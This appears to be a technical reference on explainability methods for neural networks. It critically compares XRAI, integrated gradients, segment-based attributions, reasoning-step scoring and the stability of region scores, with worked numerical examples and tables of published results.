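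A footnote in the paper allows a second gain function, which uses the union of the mask and the segment instead of only the new pixels. If this means the average score over the union, the order in the example stays the same, because A and C together average 0.067 and A and B average 0.058. But the two rules can give different orders. If the example also had a segment D with a single pixel that scored 0.02, the first rule would put D last, because its score per pixel is the lowest. The union rule would put D second, because one weak pixel hardly lowers the average of the mask (A and D together average 0.084). Kapishnikov and colleagues report their results with the union, although they say that the other rule can work better, so a comparison with XRAI should state which rule it used.

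### The argument for regions

Kapishnikov and colleagues use a test on two-pixel images to support scoring regions instead of single pixels. If setting a feature to 0 changes the output by Δy, the feature's score must be at least some small fraction of Δy. They generate many random functions of two brightness values between 0 and 255. Each function equals 1 at (127, 127), takes random values between 0 and 0.5 at the other points of a 20 × 20 grid, and varies smoothly in between. A small change to either pixel at the peak makes the output drop sharply, so both pixels matter.

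The gradient at the peak is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both fail. Integrated gradients sometimes fails too, by giving one of the pixels a score of about 0. Its scores depend on the random hills and valleys between the baseline and the peak, which are unrelated to how the function behaves near the input. In a real network, a different learning rate or different starting weights could cause the same kind of variation. However, the two scores always add up to 1 in the paper's runs, and Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that the score for a group of pixels is more reliable than the score for a single pixel.

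This conclusion doesn't follow, because the group here is the whole image. Completeness requires the image's attributions to sum to the output at the peak minus the output at the baseline, so a method that divided this total at random would also pass.

A region smaller than the image has no such guarantee. One example is the model min(x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄) on a four-pixel image, with a baseline of zeros and the input (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). On the straight line, the first sum is α and the second is 2α, so the minimum is always the first sum. Integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ 0.5 each, and gives x₃ and x₄ 0. The region made of x₃ and x₄ therefore scores 0, although setting both pixels to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the region fails the same test as the single pixels.

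The paper's other evidence is a photograph of a cat and a dog. For the class "cat", the pixel scores sum to a positive number inside the cat's bounding box and a negative number inside the dog's. Kapishnikov and colleagues explain this by imagining the animals added to an empty image one at a time. The cat raises the output from near 0 to 1, and the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so by completeness the dog should get −0.4. But completeness covers only the total change from baseline to photograph, and along the straight-line path both animals appear together. In the four-pixel example, adding the second region last raises the output by 1, but that region's score is still 0.

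Summing can still help when errors in the pixel scores have random signs, because they partly cancel within a region, but it can't correct for credit assigned to the wrong region.

XRAI also depends on the trained network only through the pixel scores, which determine how it ranks regions. The outlines of the regions come from the photograph. Kapishnikov and colleagues reason that if integrated gradients changes when the network does, XRAI must change as well, but this is true only of the ranking. Even random pixel scores would produce neat patches that follow the edges of objects, so a tidy XRAI map doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

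### Performance information curves

To compare XRAI with other methods, Kapishnikov and colleagues designed a version of the insertion test that starts with a blurred photograph and sharpens the highest-ranked pixels first, so that the result looks like a picture with an out-of-focus background. They measure the image's information content at each stage and plot two curves against it. One shows the network's accuracy, and the other, the softmax information curve, shows the probability of the original class as a share of its value for the full photograph. A larger area under either curve is better.

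They measure the amount of information by the file size of the partly sharpened image, losslessly compressed, relative to the file size of the original. They argue that using the share of the area that is sharp would heavily penalise connected regions, because a grainy map can spread the same number of pixels over much more of the picture. Pixels on edges also reveal more than pixels in smooth areas, since a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a small patch of its fur with the same number of pixels.

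Measuring information by file size favours connected regions. Compression exploits the similarity between neighbouring pixels, and a sharp pixel is harder to predict from its neighbours when it is surrounded by blur than when it is inside a sharp patch. A thousand scattered sharp pixels will therefore usually take more bytes than a thousand in one block, so at the same file size a region method has sharpened more of the photograph. The curves measure how well the network does for a given amount of information, which is a reasonable thing to test, but they don't compare the rankings at equal numbers of pixels.

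The table gives the 2019 results for the softmax curves. The last column shows localisation, or how well the ranking separates the object's pixels from the background. Grad-CAM, the main competitor, weights the feature maps of a late network layer by their gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

| Method | ResNet50 | Inception | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.836 |
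| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.595 | 0.709 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.710 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 | – |
| Random scores | 0.445 | 0.278 | – |

XRAI starts from the same pixel scores as integrated gradients with black and white baselines, so the rise from 0.575 to 0.749 on ResNet50 comes from the grouping. Adding the white baseline to the black one had raised the score by only 0.060. Grouping the pixels raised it almost three times as much, though the measure itself favours grouping. The paper has no control that gives random scores to XRAI's own segments, so it is unclear how much of the 0.174 rise is due to connectedness alone.

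Grad-CAM's result adds to this suspicion. It produces a coarse, rounded blob but does slightly better than XRAI on ResNet50, and the two methods are within 0.003 of each other on the accuracy curves for both networks. Their maps differ more than their scores. On a photograph of a spaniel, Grad-CAM highlights one eye and expands from there, while XRAI highlights both eyes and the snout separately. When a picture contains several objects, Grad-CAM tends to highlight the space between them.

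XRAI leads most clearly in localisation, where it reaches 0.836, compared with 0.729 for the same scores without grouping. Segments that follow edges suit this test because an object's outline is usually an edge. The result is good evidence that XRAI finds objects, but these may not be the regions the network used, since it may classify a photograph by part of an object or by the background.

### Segments taken from the classifier

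XRAI's segments reflect colour, which may not match the features that the network uses. *SWAG* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021) therefore tries building segments from the network's gradients. It computes one gradient map with guided backpropagation and averages it within about 300 superpixels, which the SLIC algorithm forms by clustering pixels that are close together and similar in colour. One variant clusters by gradient as well as colour, and another uses gradient instead of colour. The table shows deletion scores on ImageNet, where lower is better.

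| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| SWAG, segments from colour | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| SWAG, segments from colour and gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 |
| SWAG, segments from gradients | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Guided backpropagation, single pixels | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| Random noise averaged in SWAG's colour segments | 0.170 | 0.210 |

The last row is a control that the information curves lack, and it shows that the shape of the segments can't explain SWAG's result. But the scores also improve steadily as the segments follow the gradients more closely, and they are best with no segments. Averaging loses precision, and more precise attributions score better on this deletion test. Using more superpixels also improved the deletion score, but object localization got worse beyond 200 to 300 superpixels.

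In a retraining test, regions did better than pixels, reversing the earlier order. On bird photographs, SWAG with colour segments scored 0.173 and guided backpropagation 0.231, where lower is again better. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that retraining tests favour compact blocks. Guided backpropagation also fails the check with randomised weights, so its excellent deletion score shouldn't count for much. Hartley and colleagues left XRAI out of the retraining test because it took about 31 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for SWAG.

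Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, use the network's internal activations instead of its gradients. They enlarge the activations of several layers to the size of the image and use them to cluster the pixels, usually into 5 or 10 groups, so that pixels the network represents similarly end up in the same segment. In one example, networks whose training classes include cars but not people were given a photograph of a person by a car. Felzenszwalb's algorithm gives the car's door handle its own segment. The new method puts the person in the same segment as the wheels, and separates them only when the number of clusters or the choice of layers changes.

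Boubekki and colleagues take this as a sign that the person matters little to the network. The clustering doesn't establish this, because similar activations don't show whether the output depends on them. The clustering also starts from random positions, so the borders change from run to run. Still, the approach addresses a weakness of colour segments, and it works with any pixel-level method, including integrated gradients and XRAI.

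### Segments from Segment Anything and similar models

General segmentation models can now outline whole objects and their parts. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) takes regions from one such model, Segment Anything, and gives each region an approximate Shapley value. To save time, it trains a small substitute network for each image and computes the values on that, but one explanation still takes about four minutes.

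On ImageNet their insertion score was 83.4 per cent and their deletion score 23.8 per cent, against 68.8 and 36.2 per cent for integrated gradients on ordinary superpixels. This comparison changes both the regions and the scoring method, and another of their results suggests that the scoring method matters a good deal. LIME, which hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the outputs, reached 76.6 and 25.3 per cent on ordinary superpixels. Changing only the scoring method therefore closed about half of the insertion gap and nearly nine tenths of the deletion gap. The paper does not test XRAI, so its results don't show whether better segments would help a gradient-based method.

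Masks from Segment Anything can overlap and leave parts of the image uncovered. The version of the Shapley value in *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) requires regions that cover the whole image without overlapping, so the method builds a tree of regions instead. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions, preferring pairs that together are small, uniform in colour and compact. To explain a prediction, it starts with the whole image and repeatedly splits the region with the highest score in two. It measures the effect of each part with and without the other, then averages the two results. The segments can therefore become finer where the network responds, whereas XRAI can only choose from the segments it made at the start.

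XRAI could use overlapping masks without modification, since it counts each pixel once. It could also use masks that leave gaps, because it can end when it runs out of segments, but it would not rank the pixels in the gaps. The explanation could therefore omit an important watermark that the segmentation model had missed.

Named segments have a similar limitation. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) average any saliency map within segments such as "eyes" or "mane". To get these segments, they give a list of names to the segmentation model DINO-X. They then widen each mask by 2 pixels, for much the same reason as XRAI. Because the segments have names, their scores can be combined over many photographs, even if the same feature appears in different places.

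In one experiment, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to some of the zebra images. The watermark stood out in the combined scores once about 15 per cent of the zebras had one, while accuracy on unmarked images stayed fairly steady until 25 per cent. The scores therefore revealed the problem earlier than accuracy did. However, Hinns and Martens had added "watermark" to the list of names themselves. A user who did not suspect a watermark would have to rely on the segmentation model to find it unprompted. The default way of combining the scores also ranks a segment last in any photograph where the model fails to detect it, so a feature's overall rank depends partly on how easy it is to detect.

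For some models, grouping is a practical necessity. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) considers medical scans of 512³ points with 17 kinds of tissue to label. Scoring every point for every label produces more than two billion numbers per scan, so the paper adds up the scores within regions such as the labelled organs.

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a prior segmentation. It uses the classifier's gradients to adjust one smooth outline until the region inside is enough to preserve the prediction and removing that region destroys it. The region has to be star-convex, which means that a straight line from a central point to any other point in the region stays inside it. This rules out scattered specks that might fool the network. It also means that one outline can't enclose both goldfinches without including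 the background between them, whereas XRAI can leave that background out.

### XRAI in newer comparisons

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a ResNet-18 trained to detect melanoma. It scored each method's maps by their overlap with the marked lesions, from 0 for no overlap to 0.9 for a perfect match at every threshold.

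| Method | All lesions | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.184 | 0.106 | 0.254 |
| LIME | 0.141 | 0.061 | 0.194 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.171 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.097 | 0.070 | 0.121 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.087 |

XRAI comes first in every size group, although on small lesions it is only just ahead of Blur Integrated Gradients. Its overall score corresponds to an average overlap of about 20 per cent, so even the best method's maps mostly fail to match the lesion. The ranking also depends on the threshold used to turn a map into a region. At a threshold of 0.7, LIME ranked above XRAI, with an overlap of 0.157 compared with 0.148.

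Grouping explains only part of the threefold lead over integrated gradients. Aksoy ran integrated gradients with only 25 steps and a baseline of zeros, which represents the average colour in standardised images like these, while XRAI normally uses black and white baselines. The thresholds also favour regions, because the program rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and a few extreme pixels can then leave the rest of a grainy map below most thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, integrated gradients overlapped with the lesion by just 2 per cent.

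Boubekki and colleagues got a mixed result with bird photographs. They drew a box around the high-scoring area and counted how often it matched the box around the bird, then averaged the results over a lenient, a medium and a strict standard for a match.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 54.4% | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 32.0% | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| XRAI, averaged over activation segments | 63.5% | 36.2% | 34.8% |

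XRAI located the birds much better than integrated gradients on VGG16 but worse on both ResNets. Averaging its map over segments from the network's activations improved its results on all three networks. The gain was largest under the strict standard on VGG16 and under the medium standard on the ResNets, where XRAI still did worse than integrated gradients. XRAI's advantage in finding objects, its strongest result in 2019, therefore depends on the network and the photographs.

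## Scoring passages of text and steps of reasoning

Integrated gradients requires an input that can change gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. A word can't be partly present, so for text the method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It moves each token's embedding along a straight line from a baseline embedding to its actual value, scores every number in the list, and adds up those scores to get one score for the token.

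Suppose the embedding of "good" is (0.6, −0.2, 0.4), the baseline is all zeros, and the average slopes are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each number by its slope gives scores of 0.6, −0.1 and −0.2, which add up to a score of 0.3 for "good". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Because the sum keeps the signs, the token scores add up to the change in the model's output.

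### The zero vector, the padding token and the mask token

Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the zero vector as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they concede that this vector isn't a valid input for a text model. Another common choice is the padding token, which programs add to short texts to make them the same length as longer ones. BERT and similar models also have a mask token, which replaces random words during training so that the model learns to predict them. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that this training should leave the mask token about equally close to every word, whereas the untrained padding token might happen to be close to a word with a definite meaning.

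The mask token also comes closer than the padding token to the near-zero output that a baseline should have. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports an output of 0.08 for a sequence of 50 mask tokens and 0.69 for 50 padding tokens, but about 1.4 for a single token of either kind.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested the baselines by planting clue words in the training texts. A model trained on these texts relied on the clues, since it was almost 100 per cent accurate on test texts where only the clue gave the answer, while a model trained without clues was right half the time. The table shows the share of clue words that ranked at the top for BERT. The last column uses no baseline and scores each token by the size of its gradient.

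| Texts and clue | Zero vector | Padding | Mask | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, one word | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Short reviews, two words in order | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Long reviews, one word | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Long reviews, two words in order | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The mask token was the best baseline, or tied for best, in eight of the nine combinations of texts and clues. But the gradient did at least as well as integrated gradients in all nine. With an LSTM, an older kind of network, integrated gradients did better. The gradient found only about half of the two-word clues, while integrated gradients on the logits found 67 to 95 per cent. The results come from one trained copy of each model, so small differences mean little.

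Bastings and colleagues found that on BERT, integrated gradients from the zero vector had exactly the same precision as gradient times input, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This is probably because BERT first rescales each token's vector to a standard size. If so, shrinking the whole vector changes nothing until it reaches zero, and the extra steps multiply every score by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

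Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which predict one token after another and usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a model that learned to fill in masked text, and points out that autoregressive models never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Evidence on how well integrated gradients works for language models is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares it with gradient times input on six autoregressive models and two tasks. Integrated gradients did clearly worse in six of the twelve combinations, about the same in five and clearly better in one, but the comparison used only 20 integration steps, and language models can need hundreds. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on language models.

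### Embeddings that match no word

Most of the straight path is out-of-distribution, whichever baseline the user picks. A vocabulary is a finite set of points in the embedding space, and a point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding token normally matches none of them.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes closer to real words. Starting at the actual word, their program repeats two operations:

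1. Choose an anchor word from the current word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space.
2. Adjust the anchor's embedding so that every number in it lies between the values for the original word and the baseline.

For example, suppose the word is (1, 0.8), the baseline is (0, 0) and the anchor is (0.6, 0.9). The program keeps the 0.6 because it lies between 0 and 1. The 0.9 is above 0.8, so the program replaces it with a value one step from the word towards the baseline. With ten steps, this value is 0.72, and the path goes through (0.6, 0.72). The adjustment moves the point off the real word, so the path gets closer to real words but doesn't stay on them. On one model, the average distance to the closest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227.

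The method beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and data set. But the distance to real words correlated only weakly with the test scores (0.32 on average), and Sanyal and Ren don't claim that one causes the other.

Enguehard repeated the comparison with both tokens as baselines. The table shows how much the predicted class's probability fell after the top 20 per cent of words were deleted from short film reviews, so a larger fall is better. Enguehard's own sequential method moves one word at a time from the baseline to its actual value and keeps the others unchanged.

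| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

With the padding token, the discretized method beat the ordinary one on this test in all nine combinations of model and data set. With the mask token, it lost in all nine. Its original advantage therefore seems to come largely from compensating for a poor baseline, much as a better path did for images. (Enguehard also reports log-odds, but those changed between the two sets of results even for gradient times input, which has no baseline. The test itself was probably different, so the deletion figures are safer.)

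The sequential method's results hardly depend on the choice of baseline token, presumably because most of the sentence stays unchanged. The method needs one full calculation per word, but with 10 steps it still outperformed ordinary integrated gradients with 250. Its scores don't add up to a single change in output, because each word has a different baseline sentence.

### Strength and consistency of reasoning segments

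Current language models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues use integrated gradients to find the parts of this reasoning that matter for the answer. They split the reasoning into segments wherever a paragraph begins with a transition such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "However". They then score every token for its effect on the prediction of the correct answer, usually with the padding token as the baseline and 50 integration steps.

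The square-root rule described earlier gives a segment of N tokens its strength, and comparing its signed and absolute sums gives its consistency:

strength = Σ|IG| / √N

consistency = |Σ IG| / Σ|IG|

If a segment's four tokens score 0.4, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, the absolute scores add up to 1, so its strength is 1/√4 = 0.5. The signed scores add up to 0.6, so its consistency is 0.6/1 = 0.6. A segment with four scores of 0.25 has the same strength but a consistency of 1.

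Wang and colleagues rank the segments by strength and keep the top ones until they hold a chosen share of the trace's total strength. They then drop those with very high consistency. They take uniform signs as a mark of shallow text, such as a needless explanation of an answer already found, and mixed signs as a mark of reflection, where the model tries ideas and rejects some. This reading is plausible, but mixed signs could also come from noise in the scores, which is a real possibility with 50 steps on a long trace.

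In both correct and incorrect traces, 30 to 40 per cent of the segments held 80 per cent of the total strength. Wang and colleagues conclude that long traces are highly redundant. But segment length may explain part of this concentration. If every token had an absolute score of 1, a segment of 400 tokens would have a strength of 20 and one of 25 tokens a strength of 5. In a trace with three of the long segments and seven of the short ones, 30 per cent of the segments would hold 63 per cent of the strength, even though no token matters more than any other. The segments Wang and colleagues select do tend to be longer than the rest. Shuffling the token scores within each trace would show how much of the concentration remains when scores are no longer tied to particular tokens.

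They also checked the selection against the model's behaviour. They gave the model the trace one segment at a time, had it answer after each addition, and measured its confidence as the share of correct answers in 32 attempts. The selected segments raised this confidence significantly more than the others. The cut-offs for this comparison were set by intuition, at 80 per cent of the strength and a consistency of 0.95, so the result is fair evidence that the scores measure something real. They later lowered the strength cut-off to 70 per cent because that widened the gap, so the wider gap isn't independent support.

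### What the training gains support

Wang and colleagues selected segments to improve training. They fine-tuned models on worked solutions to 817 mathematics problems. The model still received each full trace, but only the selected segments counted in the training loss. The table gives the smallest model's average accuracy over six tests, first when it always chose the most likely next token and then when it sampled tokens at random. The length given is for the first setting.

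| Text that counts in training | Accuracy, most likely token | Accuracy, sampling | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 44.8% | 50.9% | 16,520 |
| Random segments | 45.1% | 50.8% | 15,138 |
| Segments that directly raise confidence | 44.7% | 50.3% | 15,479 |
| Everything up to the first correct answer | 46.2% | 51.0% | 15,238 |
| Tokens with the highest absolute scores | 46.1% | 50.8% | 14,612 |
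| Strong segments | 46.9% | 51.4% | 14,715 |
| Strong segments without very high consistency | 46.9% | 51.7% | 13,506 |

The reported improvements of up to 4.7 per cent in accuracy and 18 per cent in answer length come from comparing the first and last rows. The 4.7 per cent is relative, and the absolute gain is 2.1 percentage points. With sampling, the accuracy gain shrinks to 0.8 points, and the answers are 6.5 per cent shorter. The average also gives small tests as much weight as large ones. On a competition with 30 problems, the model solved 12 instead of 8, which by itself adds 2.2 points to the average. On another with 40 problems, it solved four fewer. Larger models improved too, by 0.3 to 3.4 points, so the benefit is probably real but small.

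This supports the selection rule as a way to choose training text. It doesn't show that the scores are faithful, because a rule can pick good training text without identifying what the scored model relied on. Stopping at the first correct answer uses no attributions, yet it achieved two thirds of the gain in the first accuracy column. Selecting long segments and leaving out repetition might also achieve much of that gain. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matched the number of segments (about a third) but not their length, and the third selected by the rule held 45 per cent of the tokens.

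Another problem is that a 7-billion-parameter model produced all the attributions, while the table reports test results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on traces from other models. Those results can't show whether the attributions are faithful, because faithfulness concerns what the first model's prediction depends on. A direct test would remove or alter the selected segments and measure the effect on the first model's answer, with random segments of the same length as a control.

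### Where the cuts fall

The ranking also depends on the list of transition words. Suppose a cut halves the segment with scores of 0.4, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, and another segment has scores of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2.

| Segment | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Undivided segment | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| First half | 0.57 | 1 |
| Second half | 0.14 | 1 |

The undivided segment ranks below the rival, but its first half ranks above the rival. Both halves then fail the consistency rule, whose final threshold is 0.8, so splitting the segment removes the whole passage from training even though no token score has changed. The halves also have a combined strength of 0.71 instead of 0.50, so splitting a passage more finely can increase its share of the total. Signed sums are easier to follow here because the halves' scores, 0.8 and −0.2, still add up to the original 0.6.

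Wang and colleagues also tried a list with broader transition words, such as "But" and "Hmm", which raised the average number of segments per trace from 22.5 to 33.5. When the model always chose the most likely token, accuracy rose from 46.9 to 51.5 per cent, more than twice the gain from selecting segments at all. With sampling, it fell from 51.7 to 51.5 per cent. They suggest that shorter segments suit traces from stronger models, which contain fewer meaningless fillers. Because the effect depended on how tokens were chosen, I doubt that either list is better in general.

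### Removing or replacing a step

A more direct way to score a step is to delete it and see how the answer changes. Wang and colleagues reject this method because later text often makes up for the missing step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same problem after intervening on one important step, when the model could still recover the correct answer from the others.

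Suppose a reasoning trace derives the answer twice, and either derivation is enough. The function 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) models this case, since it equals 1 if at least one derivation is present and 0 if both are missing.

| Method | First derivation | Second derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Add them in order | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |

Each of these results is calculated correctly, but the methods measure different things. Removing a step tests whether the answer needs it when everything else stays, and adding steps in order shows when the answer becomes available. Integrated gradients divides the credit between the two copies. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) combines the share of steps whose removal changes the answer (necessity) with the share that give the answer alone (sufficiency), using the formula necessity ×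 (1 − sufficiency). The example would score 0, the value for a model that doesn't depend on its steps, even though removing both derivations makes the output 0.

The distinction may explain an apparent conflict over late steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer's probability through the trace and found that it often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Later steps left it unchanged, and stopping once it had settled shortened traces by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of performance. Yet 40 per cent of the segments that Wang and colleagues call important come after the first correct answer. Integrated gradients can give credit to a late check that repeats the result, like the second derivation in the table, even when the check doesn't change the answer's probability.

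The wording of a step is a poor indicator of how much it affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) generated many continuations from each point in a trace and counted how often they ended in the original answer. Two self-checking remarks looked almost interchangeable, but only one had a large effect, raising the chance of that answer by 0.42.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measure a step's effect on every later step as well as on the answer. They remove one unit of text at a time, record how the log-probability of each later unit changes, and fit a linear model to the results. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of units, because the model doesn't have to generate new text. Across four models and five data sets, their scores were more faithful than those of another masking method in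 nearly all the tests. But the tests also removed units, which favours a method based on removal, and they didn't include integrated gradients.

Replacing a reasoning step rather than deleting it avoids leaving a gap. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) changed the text of one model's stated steps, and the answer flipped in 88 per cent of cases. Replacing the step's internal representation produced the predicted new answer in about 77 per cent of cases. The model evidently uses these steps, but the size of the effect depends on whether the researcher edits the text or the representation.

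The replacement also has to make sense in context. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Changing only "Palm" could produce a city that doesn't exist, so the user can treat the whole name, or the city and state together, as one segment and replace it with another real place.

### DeltaTrace

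*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs of the scores, which Wang and colleagues discard when they measure strength. It attributes a fixed response to the prompt's tokens, so it shows which parts of the question and its context support the reasoning, not which reasoning steps support the answer. The program runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen tokens replaced by the end-of-sequence token. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and a negative score means the sentence made the response less likely.

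DeltaTrace works backwards through the network once, using the slope between the two runs at each operation, instead of averaging gradients over many steps. For the saturating function from the start of this reference, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, that slope is ½, and ½ × 2 gives the correct score of 1. For a product, DeltaTrace splits the joint effect equally, so x₁x₂ at (2, 3) again gives 3 and 3.

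For products of more than two features, this shortcut makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. When all three features in x₁x₂x₃ change from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives each feature ⅓. Under DeltaTrace's rules, a network that multiplies x₁ and x₂ first gives them ¼ each and x₃ ½, while a network that multiplies x₂ and x₃ first gives x₁ ½ and the other two ¼ each. The scores add up to 1 in both cases, but the two networks compute the same function, so DeltaTrace, like DeepLIFT, lacks implementation invariance.

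On the language model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion scores of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. This test may favour DeltaTrace, because it replaces deleted tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. A more independent test is finding planted evidence. In a task with two facts hidden among distractors, the 10 per cent of tokens that DeltaTrace ranked highest contained 67 per cent of the evidence, compared with 46 per cent for FlashTrace, the main competitor. Liang and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients, so it is unclear whether DeltaTrace's signed scores find evidence better than ordinary signed sums would.

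## Whether region scores are more stable and as faithful

Grouping features leaves the user with fewer scores to read, and many researchers expect those scores to be more stable too. That depends on what changes. Studies of stability have changed different things:

- the network, by training it again with another random seed or on other data
- the random samples that a method such as LIME draws
- the input, by an amount too small to matter
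- the segmentation
- the baseline

Most of the evidence in favour of regions concerns retrained networks.

### Why averaging brings two maps closer together

In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that grouping can make gradient maps more stable when the network is retrained. They replace each pixel's score with the average score in its superpixel. They measure the distance between two maps as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences, and averaging can never increase this distance.

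Suppose two equally accurate networks score the two pixels of a segment as follows:

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Network B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The pixel maps are √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72 apart. After averaging, the networks' scores differ by 0.1 at both pixels, so the distance falls to √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14.

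The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Here the square of the average difference is 0.01, and the average of the squared differences is 0.26. Applying the inequality to each segment and summing proves the claim for the whole image.

Gong and colleagues also show that averaging reduces each segment's squared distance by its number of pixels times the variance of the differences within it. In the example, this is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the squared distance falls from 0.52 to 0.02. If the networks had differed by 0.2 in the same direction at both pixels, the variance would be 0 and averaging would change nothing, because it doesn't remove differences between the networks' segment averages.

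The proof holds for any fixed way of dividing the image, including a random one, so it does not require superpixels. In the extreme case where the whole image is one segment, every pixel gets the same score. With integrated gradients, that score is the change in output from the baseline to the input, divided by the number of pixels. Two networks with the same outputs at the baseline and the input would therefore have identical maps. These maps would be perfectly stable but useless, because they would not show which parts of the image affected the output.

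A smaller distance also doesn't guarantee that the same segment ranks highest for both networks. Suppose the pixel scores for network A are 0.90 and 0.10 in one segment, and 0.50 and 0.48 in another. The scores for network B are the same, except that the 0.10 is 0.06. The four pixels rank in the same order for both networks. But the segment averages are 0.50 and 0.49 for network A, and 0.48 and 0.49 for network B. Averaging reduces the distance between the networks' scores from 0.04 to 0.03, but the first segment now ranks highest for network A and the second for network B.

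Gong and colleagues measure a map's error by how far it is from the map of an ideally trained network. They conclude that grouping narrows the gap between this error on training images and on new ones, but their proofs show only that grouping lowers an upper limit on the gap. The gap could still widen, for example if grouping halved the error on training images and left it unchanged on new ones.

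### Networks trained more than once

To test the idea, Gong and colleagues split the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into separate subsets and trained a ResNet-18 on each. For ImageNet, they downloaded two versions of the EfficientNet-B0 network from different software packages, so the CIFAR-10 experiment is the clearer test of a change in training data.

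They compared the networks' maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which combines differences in brightness, contrast and structure. Identical maps score 1. Pixel maps scored low for almost every method, but averaging them within superpixels raised the scores considerably. The grouped maps were also more stable than those of LIME, XRAI and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.

Gong and colleagues think their method beat XRAI because it uses a fixed set of segments. XRAI's candidate segments also depend only on the photograph, but they overlap, and the pixel scores determine which segment a pixel is assigned to first. A small change in the scores can therefore give a pixel a very different rank.

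In another test, they trained networks on five overlapping portions of CIFAR-10 and measured the distance between maps. Grouping again gave a smaller distance, but this is weak additional evidence because the proof already guarantees that result unless the program rescales the maps before comparing them.

Results from speech are less encouraging. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained a speech model nine times with different random seeds for each of three tasks: identifying the speaker, identifying the speaker's gender, and recognising a spoken command. The models were at least 99 per cent accurate. For each pair of models, they measured the overlap between the highest-scoring 20 per cent of positions in a recording. Random scores would give an overlap of about 20 per cent.

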